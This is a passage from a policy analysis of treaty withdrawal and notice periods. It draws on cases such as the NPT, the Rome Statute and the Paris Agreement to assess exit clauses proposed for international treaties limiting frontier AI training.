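The United States' notice to leave the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency that sets rules for international mail, is the only one of the five cases in which a state stayed because it got most of what it wanted. The United States objected to the low rates the union set for delivering small parcels from abroad, which it thought gave Chinese sellers an unfair advantage over American ones. It gave a year's notice in October 2018 and kept negotiating. In September 2019, about three weeks before the exit date, the members agreed that countries receiving large amounts of mail could set their own rates.

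The deadline probably helped, because an American exit could have disrupted mail to and from the United States, and the other members had a year to decide what to concede to avoid that. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's argument in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that powerful states can use withdrawal to push an organization into reform. They also find that when a region's dominant state leaves an organization, it often returns after reforms. In an AI treaty, a powerful member might give notice to bargain for looser limits.

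### Extending the British withdrawal

The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and was due to leave the European Union two years later. By then the House of Commons had repeatedly rejected the government's withdrawal agreement. The European Council postponed the exit three times, first to 12 April 2019, then to 31 October and finally to 31 January 2020.

Both sides accepted the extensions, which added ten months in total, because neither wanted the United Kingdom to leave without an agreement. The Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled in December 2018 that the United Kingdom could revoke its notice without anyone's permission, so British opponents of leaving could use the extra time to campaign for a reversal. They lost the general election of December 2019 to a government that had promised to complete the exit.

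### Exits that went ahead

The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the election that Trump lost. Biden could not revoke the notice because he did not take office until January, so he had to rejoin. A notice period 11 weeks longer would have let him cancel the exit. Huikuri and Shim point out that the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days, and they credit the exit clause with limiting the withdrawal's real impact.

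The wait had less effect on US emissions policy. According to Huikuri and Shim, the government said it would meet its commitments until the exit date. But Trump had announced in 2017 that he would stop pursuing the country's emissions target. This broke no binding rule, because the agreement requires parties to set targets but not to meet them.

Other parties publicly reaffirmed their own commitments, a reaction that Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* describes as defiance. None of them left before the United States rejoined. Trump gave notice of the second US withdrawal a week after his inauguration in January 2025, so the year of notice ended long before the next presidential election. In January 2026, the month the withdrawal took effect, the White House announced that the United States would also leave the framework convention under which the Paris Agreement was made.

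Trump's second notice to the WHO, also in January 2025, gave the agency's other members a year to prepare for losing its largest contributor. In May 2025 they cut the planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and agreed to raise their own dues. The United States meanwhile stopped its funding and recalled its staff, so much of the damage came before the exit date. The US government considers the withdrawal complete, although it left about $260 million in dues unpaid. Congress had made paying outstanding dues a condition of leaving when it approved membership in 1948.

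The five withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention are the most recent examples from arms control. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they decided after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they might need anti-personnel mines. Their parliaments approved the exits by wide margins, in Finland by 157 votes to 18. Finland, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to manufacture mines once the treaty no longer bound them. Lithuania's withdrawal went ahead despite a change of prime minister in September 2025. Other members and the UN Secretary-General objected, but they had nothing to offer that would have made the five governments feel safer from Russia.

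Leaving a treaty can harm a state's relations with the remaining members after the notice period ends. Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty that stayed in force for the others. He compared how often the treaty's members and non-members ratified other agreements with that state before and after it left. In the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state, while ratifications by non-members changed little. The decline extended to agreements on other subjects only when the state had left a security or economic treaty. This may make a government more reluctant to leave, but a drop of that size over seven years would do little to deter a state that could gain a military advantage within months.

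### Did longer periods produce more reversals?

Five of the ten withdrawals with a year's notice were reversed, compared with none of the seven with six months' notice and neither of the two with two years' notice. These counts are misleading as an argument for a one-year notice period, because all seven of the six-month cases concern weapons and none of the one-year cases do. A government that thinks it needs a weapon for its defense may be harder to dissuade, however long it has to wait.

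Comparing withdrawals from the same treaty avoids this problem. The five Rome Statute notices in the table all had a one-year period. Gambia and Hungary reversed theirs after elections brought in governments that wanted to stay, and South Africa reversed its notice after a court ruling. The governments of Burundi and the Philippines stayed in power, and their withdrawals went ahead. The two American notices to the WHO are an even clearer comparison, because the country, the organization, the president who gave notice and the length of the period were all the same. Trump gave the first notice four months before an election he lost and the second at the start of a new term.

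Elections and court rulings can reverse a notice only if they come before the exit date, so the length of the period still matters. The next table shows how long each reversal took. For the Universal Postal Union, the table counts the time up to the members' agreement in September 2019.

| Case | Days from notice to reversal | In time under three months' notice? | In time under six months' notice? |
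|---|---|---|---|
| Gambia, Rome Statute | 92 | Only on the last day | Yes |
| South Africa, Rome Statute | 139 | No | Yes |
| United States, WHO | 198 | No | No |
| United States, Universal Postal Union | 343 | No | No |
| Hungary, Rome Statute | 361 | No | No |

A three-month notice period would have ended before at least four of the five reversals. A six-month period would have ended two weeks before the American decision to stay in the WHO. Even with a ten-month period, Hungary would have left the court before its election.

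These calculations assume that everyone would have kept to the same schedule under a shorter notice period, which is doubtful. Magyar's government rushed its bill through parliament because the exit was days away. The postal negotiators might have settled earlier if their deadline had been earlier, and South Africa's opposition could have asked the court for an urgent order. But the date of the American inauguration would have stayed the same. The calculations are therefore more reliable for elections held on a fixed date than for negotiations or lawsuits.

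Governments also choose when to give notice. A president who expects to lose an election might give notice early enough to leave before a successor takes over, while one who wants concessions may prefer a long wait. Huikuri and Shim argue that exit clauses affect when states leave once they have decided to go, and that treaties with easy exits do not necessarily lose more members. The two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement are consistent with this. Lock-in and notice together delayed the first exit by more than three years after Trump announced it, but did not stop him from leaving.

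Nineteen well-known cases cannot show how often a longer notice period would prevent an exit. Dramatic reversals are more likely to become well known, and seven of the notices came from one country. A proper test would need a complete list of notices, including those that governments later revoked, but the large studies by Helfer and Schmidt count withdrawals rather than notices. The test would also have to compare treaties on similar subjects and record whether an election or court case was due during the notice period.

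Withdrawals from the Rome Statute will provide more evidence in 2027. Niger gave notice on 18 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Niger : Retrait* (2026). Burkina Faso and Mali followed on 24 June, and Chad on 27 July. Al-Haq's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* (2026) reports that Venezuela has also announced its withdrawal, and that a coalition of more than 133 non-governmental organizations has called for a collective response. The leaders of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali took power in coups and face little risk of losing an election or a court case. If reversals depend mainly on elections and courts, those three countries will probably leave in June 2027, even though they have a year to reconsider, as Hungary did.

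## Can a state leave without waiting, and what can be done about it?

On 22 September 2025 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger jointly announced that they were withdrawing from the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court with immediate effect. The announcement changed nothing legally, because none of the three sent the UN Secretary-General written notice until June 2026. If they had sent it on the day of the announcement, they would have left in September 2026 instead of June 2027.

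A government that calls its exit immediate can still act as if it has already left, for instance by ignoring the court's arrest warrants. But the court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed before the exit legally takes effect. Other governments have looked for legal arguments for shortening the wait, and North Korea's is the best known.

### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Its agreement to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, took effect on 10 April 1992, according to the state news agency KCNA. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in what North Korea had declared and asked to take samples at two waste sites, but North Korea refused.

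On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), two former diplomats who had helped negotiate the treaty, report that North Korea gave as its reasons a military exercise it considered threatening and a lack of objectivity among the inspectors. In May the UN Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats opened talks with it. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea agreed to suspend it. Up to this point the notice period had worked well, since other governments had time to negotiate and North Korea stayed in the treaty.

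In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, they left on the 31st, and on 10 January 2003 the country announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day.

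North Korea argued that it had only paused its withdrawal in 1993, with one day of the notice period left, so it had just one more day to wait. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, accordingly describes the 2003 announcement as the end of a ten-year "moratorium".

This argument is weak. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but it has no rule for pausing a notice and restarting the clock years later. North Korea was also attaching new reasons to its old notice. In 2003, as Finke notes, it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. The other parties and the Security Council had no chance to respond in a single day. In North Korea's favor, the United States had accepted the word "suspend" in a joint statement in 1993, and the two governments had not settled what would happen to the remaining day.

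Governments and officials never agreed on whether or when North Korea's withdrawal took effect. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, said that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. On that view, North Korea left on 10 April 2003. VOA reported that Japan still considered North Korea a party on that date because North Korea had not followed the procedure. Finke adds that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal. However, the treaty's three depositary governments issued no statement on whether it was valid, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. At a meeting of NPT members that spring, the chair avoided a debate by keeping custody of North Korea's nameplate.

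North Korea restarted its reactor in February 2003 without waiting for a legal ruling, well within the disputed three months. Its announcement had promised that its nuclear work would for now serve only peaceful purposes such as electricity, as PBS (2003) reported, but it later said it had extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods. Nobody could verify this because the inspectors had gone. Their right to return was also in dispute, because the inspection agreement lasts only as long as North Korea is a party to the NPT, as quoted in the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*.

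North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract the withdrawal it had announced almost four years earlier.

Unless the treaty prevents it, a state could give notice once, suspend the notice on its last day, and keep the ability to leave overnight for as long as it liked. In an AI treaty, that would make a notice period of any length almost useless against that state. Negotiators could prevent this with a one-sentence clause under which a notice lapses if the state revokes or suspends it, and any later notice starts the full period again.

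### Suspending a treaty after another party's breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows states to suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach". A state commits one by rejecting the treaty without a legal basis or by violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it.

If there are more parties, the injured states have several options:

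- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations altogether if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of the last rule, and a treaty limiting frontier AI would probably qualify too. If one party secretly trained a system far above the cap, each of the others could claim the right to stop observing the cap.

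Under Article 65, a state that relies on a breach must notify the other parties in writing of what it plans to do and why, then give them at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency". It may go ahead if nobody objects. If a party does object, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement, and after 12 months without one, any party to the dispute can ask the UN Secretary-General to set up a conciliation commission. United Nations rules allow about four months to appoint the commission's five members and another 12 months for its report. The process could therefore last about 28 months after the objection, and the report would not be binding.

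A state in a hurry can avoid much of this, because the convention does not define special urgency and allows a state that gave no warning to raise the breach later, when another party complains that it has stopped complying. The United States has never joined the convention, but the International Court of Justice has treated these rules as broadly reflecting customary law.

Russia's suspension of New START shows how quickly a government can suspend a treaty. President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and a Russian law put it into effect a week later. New START had no clause on suspension. Russia accused the United States of failing to comply. The United States, which had already accused Russia of refusing inspections, called the suspension legally invalid and withheld data of its own in response. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on the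 number of weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the suspension still in place.

Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice, so suspension did not save it much time. Suspension was attractive because Russia could stop sharing information at once while the United States still observed the limits on its forces. The United States had also used suspension, together with withdrawal, when it left the INF Treaty.

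Suspension would be riskier under an AI treaty. Russia could have resumed data exchanges whenever it chose, and that would have put the two sides roughly back where they started. But if a state trained a forbidden system while an AI treaty was suspended, lifting the suspension would not remove the system or the knowledge of how to build it.

An AI treaty should not forbid suspension entirely, because honest parties would then have to stay under the cap while a violator trained above it. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach. The treaty could allow suspension only after its inspectors had confirmed a violation, give them a few weeks to reach a finding, and keep inspections going during the suspension. These rules would make it harder for a state to invent a breach as an excuse to leave early, although a state that rejected the inspectors' finding could still stop complying.

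### Claiming that circumstances have changed

Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty or another obligation to the parties. The three-month procedure in Article 65 also applies.

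Helfer notes that international law interprets such claims narrowly. The leading case concerns a 1977 treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia were to build dams on the Danube. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days. It argued that communism had fallen, the project no longer made economic sense, and scientists knew more about the environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected these arguments in 1997. It found that the political changes were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose. It also found that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, partly because the treaty had provisions for adapting to new information. Hungary had also relied on a breach by Czechoslovakia, but the court found that Hungary had announced the termination before the breach took place.

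Ukraine made a similar claim in 2025 about the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June, but under the convention Ukraine would have remained bound until its war with Russia ended. In July Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, because Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Ukraine had joined. Ukraine could not use the breach rule against Russia because Russia has never been a party.

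Several other parties objected that the convention does not permit suspension. Its members promise never to use these mines "under any circumstances", and its withdrawal clause explicitly deals with war, so it is hard to argue that the parties did not foresee war. The objectors seem to have the better legal case, even though Ukraine's military reasons are easy to understand. But their objections did not restore the ban in practice, and Ukraine was free of it sooner than the exit clause would have allowed.

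Finke suggests that Article 62 might also apply to an AI treaty. He thinks the most likely case is that a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. This could well satisfy the condition about consent. If the parties accepted limits because together they controlled nearly all frontier development, their lead over outsiders was arguably an essential basis of the agreement. They could strengthen that argument by saying so in the preamble.

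The other conditions are harder to meet. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee that an outsider might catch up. Finke designs his own withdrawal clause around an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the leading parties, and a treaty with such a clause would show that its parties had considered the danger. He makes his suggestion for a treaty with no exit clause, and it is strongest there. Even then, a court might ask why the parties had not foreseen something researchers had already described.

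It is also doubtful that being overtaken would radically transform a party's obligations. A state that had promised to limit its training compute would still have the same promise to keep. Keeping it would be more dangerous, but the International Court of Justice has required a change that makes performance essentially different from what the state originally agreed to. A lawyer might argue that restraint while a rival pulls ahead is essentially different from restraint among equals. That argument has some force for a security treaty, but it would be a weak basis for a decision this important.

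A government that believed an outsider was about to overtake it would probably claim special urgency and stop complying at once. The parties could avoid this argument by listing an outsider's progress as a ground for relaxing the limits and deciding in advance what evidence they would need.

### Leaving through a parent treaty

In 2017 the Trump administration could have left the Paris Agreement faster by leaving its parent climate convention, but it did not. In January 2026 it decided to leave the convention too, as part of a withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, but this came too late to speed up the second US exit from Paris. The convention requires a year's notice from the day the depositary receives it, so the United States could not cease to be a party to it before January 2027. The decision may have a larger effect on a later return to Paris, because only parties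 to the convention can join the agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

### What the remaining parties can do

Most proposals for dealing with sudden exits concern the NPT and followed North Korea's withdrawal. They generally try to make better use of the treaty's three-month notice period instead of lengthening it, because the treaty is very hard to amend. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all five recognized nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board. It would also bind only the states that ratified it, so a government that wanted to keep a quick exit could refuse to ratify.

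Some proposals would require the parties to meet as soon as a state gives notice. In 2005 Canada suggested that the NPT's members hold emergency meetings. The year before, a UN panel had recommended that a notice of withdrawal trigger immediate checks on whether the state had complied with the treaty. The members discussed common responses to withdrawal at their 2010 review conference but could not agree on any. Some feared that new procedures would weaken each party's right to withdraw under the treaty.

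Meetings can help when the departing state wants something the others can offer, as North Korea did in 1993, but they do little when a government has made up its mind. The members of the Open Skies Treaty held the required conference in July 2020, two months after the United States gave notice, and the United States still left that November.

The Security Council has more power than a conference of the parties. In Resolution 1887 of September 2009, it promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay". It could impose sanctions or order a state to keep admitting inspectors after withdrawal, because the Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, not the NPT. But each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so Council review might restrain only a small state that no permanent member protects. For an AI treaty, it would fail in the most important cases,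 withdrawal by the United States or China, because each could veto any action against itself.

The same resolution affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT. This removes one reason for a quick exit, because a state that inspectors are about to catch cannot escape responsibility by withdrawing. The rule does not address a state that complies until it leaves and then builds a weapon.

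Resolution 1887 encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to demand a right to take it back if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Others have proposed that inspections of such equipment continue after withdrawal. These measures would deny a departing state some of the benefits of having been a member, but they are hard to enforce. An exporter with a legal right to a reactor part still cannot collect it without the departing state's cooperation. Removing AI chips during the notice period would avoid some of this difficulty, because the state would still be bound by the treaty.

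Clauses like those in the Ottawa Convention and the Geneva Conventions prevent a state from lawfully leaving during an armed conflict, but Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention shows that a government may suspend the treaty instead. These clauses also encourage states to leave before a war starts. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the Ottawa Convention in peacetime. If they had waited until they were at war, they could not have left until it ended.

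Such a clause would also need a careful definition of armed conflict. Helfer gives the hypothetical example of an American president who tries to leave one of the Geneva Conventions during a conflict with a terrorist organization, and classes that exit as invalid. If an AI treaty counted conflicts of that kind, a state that fought armed groups abroad for twenty years might be unable to leave during that time. The major military powers would probably not accept this. A clause that applied only to wars between parties would be more likely to be adopted, but it would not cover the tense months before a war.

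### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iran could soon put the NPT's exit clause to its hardest test since 2003. It had not given notice as of 23 November 2026, when foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that the ministry had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran remained a party, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*.

The present dispute began in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Iran has since let inspectors into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that during that war a group of Iranian lawmakers introduced an urgent bill to leave the NPT, citing the treaty's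 supreme-interests clause. A parliamentary spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, asked why Western governments would object when the United States had itself left more than 60 international organizations and conventions.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations. Iranian lawmakers responded with another urgent bill to leave the NPT, which needed the speaker's approval before a debate (Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision on withdrawal would depend on American behavior, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He listed Iran's conditions for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the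 naval blockade. Iran seems to be using the threat of withdrawal to bargain, and it can do this for as long as it likes without starting the three-month notice period.

Pressure in Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew in November. On the 12th the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal (Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Members of parliament were debating it the next day (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, has said that parliament could pass a law very quickly once the country's leaders decide (Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*).

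Abolfazl Zohrevand, a member of that committee, claims that Iran need not announce anything because the attacks have already pushed it out of the treaty, according to Minval Politika's *В Иране заявили, что страна уже не член ДНЯО*. The claim has no basis in the NPT, which a party can leave only by giving notice. But attacks on nuclear sites would be a strong example of the extraordinary events that the notice must describe.

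If Iran gave notice, the Security Council would probably be too divided to do much. China and Russia voted against the IAEA board's resolution and joined Iran in condemning it, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes council action as unlikely. The council did impose sanctions after the board reported Iran in 2006. Those sanctions were suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025, so the council also has less left to threaten Iran with.

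The three months would still give other governments time to negotiate, as they did with North Korea in 1993, but they would be much less useful as a warning because the IAEA cannot verify the condition of the bombed sites or the nuclear material there. Other governments would know when Iran's obligations ended but not how soon afterwards it could build a weapon.

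## What notice periods have been proposed for AI treaties?

Published proposals for a treaty limiting frontier AI would require a departing state to give four, six or twelve months' notice. Miotti (2023) proposed six months in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed twelve in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and Finke recommended four in 2026. Governments have also negotiated a binding convention on AI through the Council of Europe, a 46-country organization that promotes human rights and democracy. The convention does not limit frontier development, and a party can leave three to four months after giving notice.

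| Text | Notice period | Grounds for leaving | Extra duties during the notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 6 months | Extraordinary events, which the state must describe | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 3 months, then until the first day of the next month | None needed | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events, but no statement | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
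| Finke | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None |

Only the four-month and twelve-month proposals come with reasons. Scher and colleagues consider how long a departing state needs to give up its AI chips and prove that it has done so, which sets a minimum notice period. Finke considers how long a state can safely keep to a treaty while a country outside it catches up, which sets a maximum.

### The 2023 draft and the Council of Europe convention

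Miotti's draft would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Its withdrawal clause is nearly the same as the NPT's, including the requirement that a state describe the extraordinary events behind its withdrawal, but Miotti doubles the notice period to six months without explaining why. The state has to notify only the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, and not the Security Council.

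A departing state could keep buying advanced chips throughout those six months, because the draft makes parties report where they keep large concentrations of them but does not limit how many they may have. The parties would have to meet only once a year, so a state could give notice after one conference and leave before the next. The draft also requires each party to test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run. Those plans would help a government stop a company on its own territory, but they would not help if the government itself wanted the run to go ahead.

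The Council of Europe's convention covers how governments and companies use AI, and requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its closest provision to a limit on development is Article 16, which requires each party to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Article 35 lets a party leave at any time without giving reasons. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since its notice arrived, so a state whose notice arrived on 10 January would leave on 1 May.

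No state is bound by the convention yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

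A treaty's notice period does not bind a state until the state ratifies the treaty. Portfolio points out that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires signatories to avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose even before they ratify it. But that duty ends as soon as a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did with the Rome Statute in 2002 in a short letter to the UN Secretary-General. If the major powers signed an AI treaty and began to comply before ratifying it, any of them could stop in the same way without warning.

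The slow ratification also suggests that an easy exit is not enough to attract members. Governments could leave this convention within four months and its obligations are general, yet in two years none of the states that signed it had ratified it. Portfolio gives domestic approval procedures as one likely cause of the delay. Another is caution about the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and could gradually make its obligations more demanding.

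### Twelve months to give up the chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks advanced AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. They think this could take decades.

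The United States and China would lead the treaty and be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. This limit is low enough to cover almost every data center that runs AI commercially. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable.

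Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the treaty's technical body twelve months' notice. During those months, it must help the other parties confirm that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy" dangerous AI after it withdraws. It must also either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them.

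Even then, the state could still face what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, any party may act to stop it, whether or not that state belongs to the treaty. Parties should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but they may then sabotage data centers by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb facilities. A party that acts must publicly explain the purpose of the action and what would end it.

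MIRI's draft is also on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article XV* has the same withdrawal terms there, and *Article I* gives the principle behind them, which is that only parties may own chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A state that leaves must therefore give up that hardware. The NPT has no such rule, so a state that leaves it keeps its reactors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in other treaties. They want leaving to be hard because one country's exit could start a race in which the others leave too.

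Other parts of the draft are meant to prevent a party from preparing its exit years ahead. The Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the parties make each year, so that no party can stockpile them and then withdraw. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter than those for chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can make them for much longer. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned about a state that joins, builds a chip industry while in good standing, and then leaves.

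The case for twelve months is less detailed. The commentary on Article XV calls the period "ample time" for the removal and cites two precedents, the Outer Space Treaty's one year and the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90 days. It does not estimate how long the removal would take. Disabling chips would probably take weeks, and shipping them abroad would take longer. Checking that the state had not hidden any clusters could be the slowest part, and a year might not be enough for a large country.

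A further difficulty would arise if the United States or China left. Under the draft, inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, on which both countries sit. A departing member is still a party during its notice period, so unless the treaty suspended its vote, it could block inspections of its own territory and refuse to approve any destination for its chips. The country that stayed would have to rely on its own intelligence, which the draft allows both countries to gather alongside the inspections. Negotiators could avoid most of these problems by removing a state's vote on matters related to its withdrawal as soon as it gives notice.

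### Would a departing state surrender its chips?

A state leaving to build more powerful AI would almost certainly keep its chips. The governments that left arms-control treaties used their notice periods to prepare for what the treaties had forbidden, and none handed over equipment first. Scher and colleagues recognize the problem, noting that North Korea left the NPT to continue its weapons program and that sanctions did not stop it.

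Some other states might comply, such as a country with few chips that wanted to leave because it disliked the inspections or the limits on research. It might still have access to AI, because the draft does not by itself stop outsiders from renting computing power in the parties' monitored data centers. A country with a large AI industry would lose much more, since the chips it gave up would be the ones that ran its ordinary commercial services.

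The rule could also harm the remaining parties. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands withdrew, the other parties would have to dismantle an industry that their own chip factories depend on, or make an exception.

The surrender rule would be useful even if a state refused to follow it. A state that gave notice but kept its chips would be breaking the treaty while still bound by it, so the others would not have to wait twelve months to learn what it intended. The refusal would also be evidence that the state planned to build forbidden AI, and Protective Actions require such evidence. Without the rule, a state could comply until its last day in the treaty and start a training run the next day.

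For this to work, the treaty would need deadlines within the twelve months, and Article XV has none. A government could promise to cooperate, spend ten months negotiating over where its chips should go, and only then refuse. A better clause might require the state to switch off its large clusters within days of giving notice and remove a fixed share of them each month. Article VII of the draft already has a similar rule, which requires chips to be off whenever inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing.

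However, stricter terms would also make governments less willing to give notice. A state that announces its exit gives its rivals a year to take away its chips or prepare an attack. If it instead expelled the inspectors overnight or trained a system in secret, it would face the same Protective Actions but have a head start. Finke argues more generally that a state is more likely to violate an AI treaty that leaves it too little freedom. MIRI's clause therefore depends on the parties catching violations quickly, because a state that expected to get away with one would have little reason to leave lawfully.

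Scher and colleagues consider a version of this objection. They accept that keeping AI chips might let a country build superintelligence before others could stop it, whereas scrapping the chips and the factories could delay it by a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips for their economic value and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They also suggest measures that would work without the departing state's cooperation, such as shut-off switches, hardware locks, or data centers in third countries, but the draft does not require any of them.

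### Can the parties threaten a state that has left?

The legal basis for Protective Actions against a former party is weak. A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state outside it without that state's consent. Parties to MIRI's draft promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but that promise would no longer bind a state that had left. An attack would have to be lawful under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties and allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The draft relies on self-defense, including pre-emptive action, but Article 51 of the Charter refers to self-defense against an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI system is one.

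Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a former party. The example supports their case only in part, because the Security Council, not the NPT's members, imposed the sanctions, and the Council did not authorize force.

The threat would probably be more convincing against a weak state than a strong one. Bombing data centers in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, and each government would know that the other wanted to avoid one. If either country decided to leave, the other could more believably threaten to leave too and start training its own systems. That threat needs no clause in the treaty, but carrying it out would start the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

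### Four months to stay ahead of an outsider

Finke's proposal addresses a different danger. A country outside the treaty that used to be far behind could acquire enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data center for them. Because the parties must still obey the limit, the outsider would soon be roughly equal to the leaders and free to pass them. Finke wants a party to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. That is only the 28th percentile in Koremenos and Nau's sample, but ordinary treaties are a poor guide to the right length for AI.

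The four-month limit that follows from Finke's reasoning leaves almost no room for delay. If a party discovered the construction on the first day and gave notice at once, its obligations would end just as the outsider's data center was ready. If the party took six weeks to confirm what the outsider was building and decide what to do, the outsider could train for six weeks before the party was free to start. A training run takes time, so the party might still finish first if it already had chips and a data center. But if it had to build its own data center after leaving, four months' notice would be too long.

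Progress in algorithms adds to the disadvantages of waiting. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, an outsider would need about 30 percent less compute after four months and 67 percent less after twelve. The parties could use the same improvements if their treaty capped only compute, as Finke assumes, but not under MIRI's draft, which also restricts research on algorithms.

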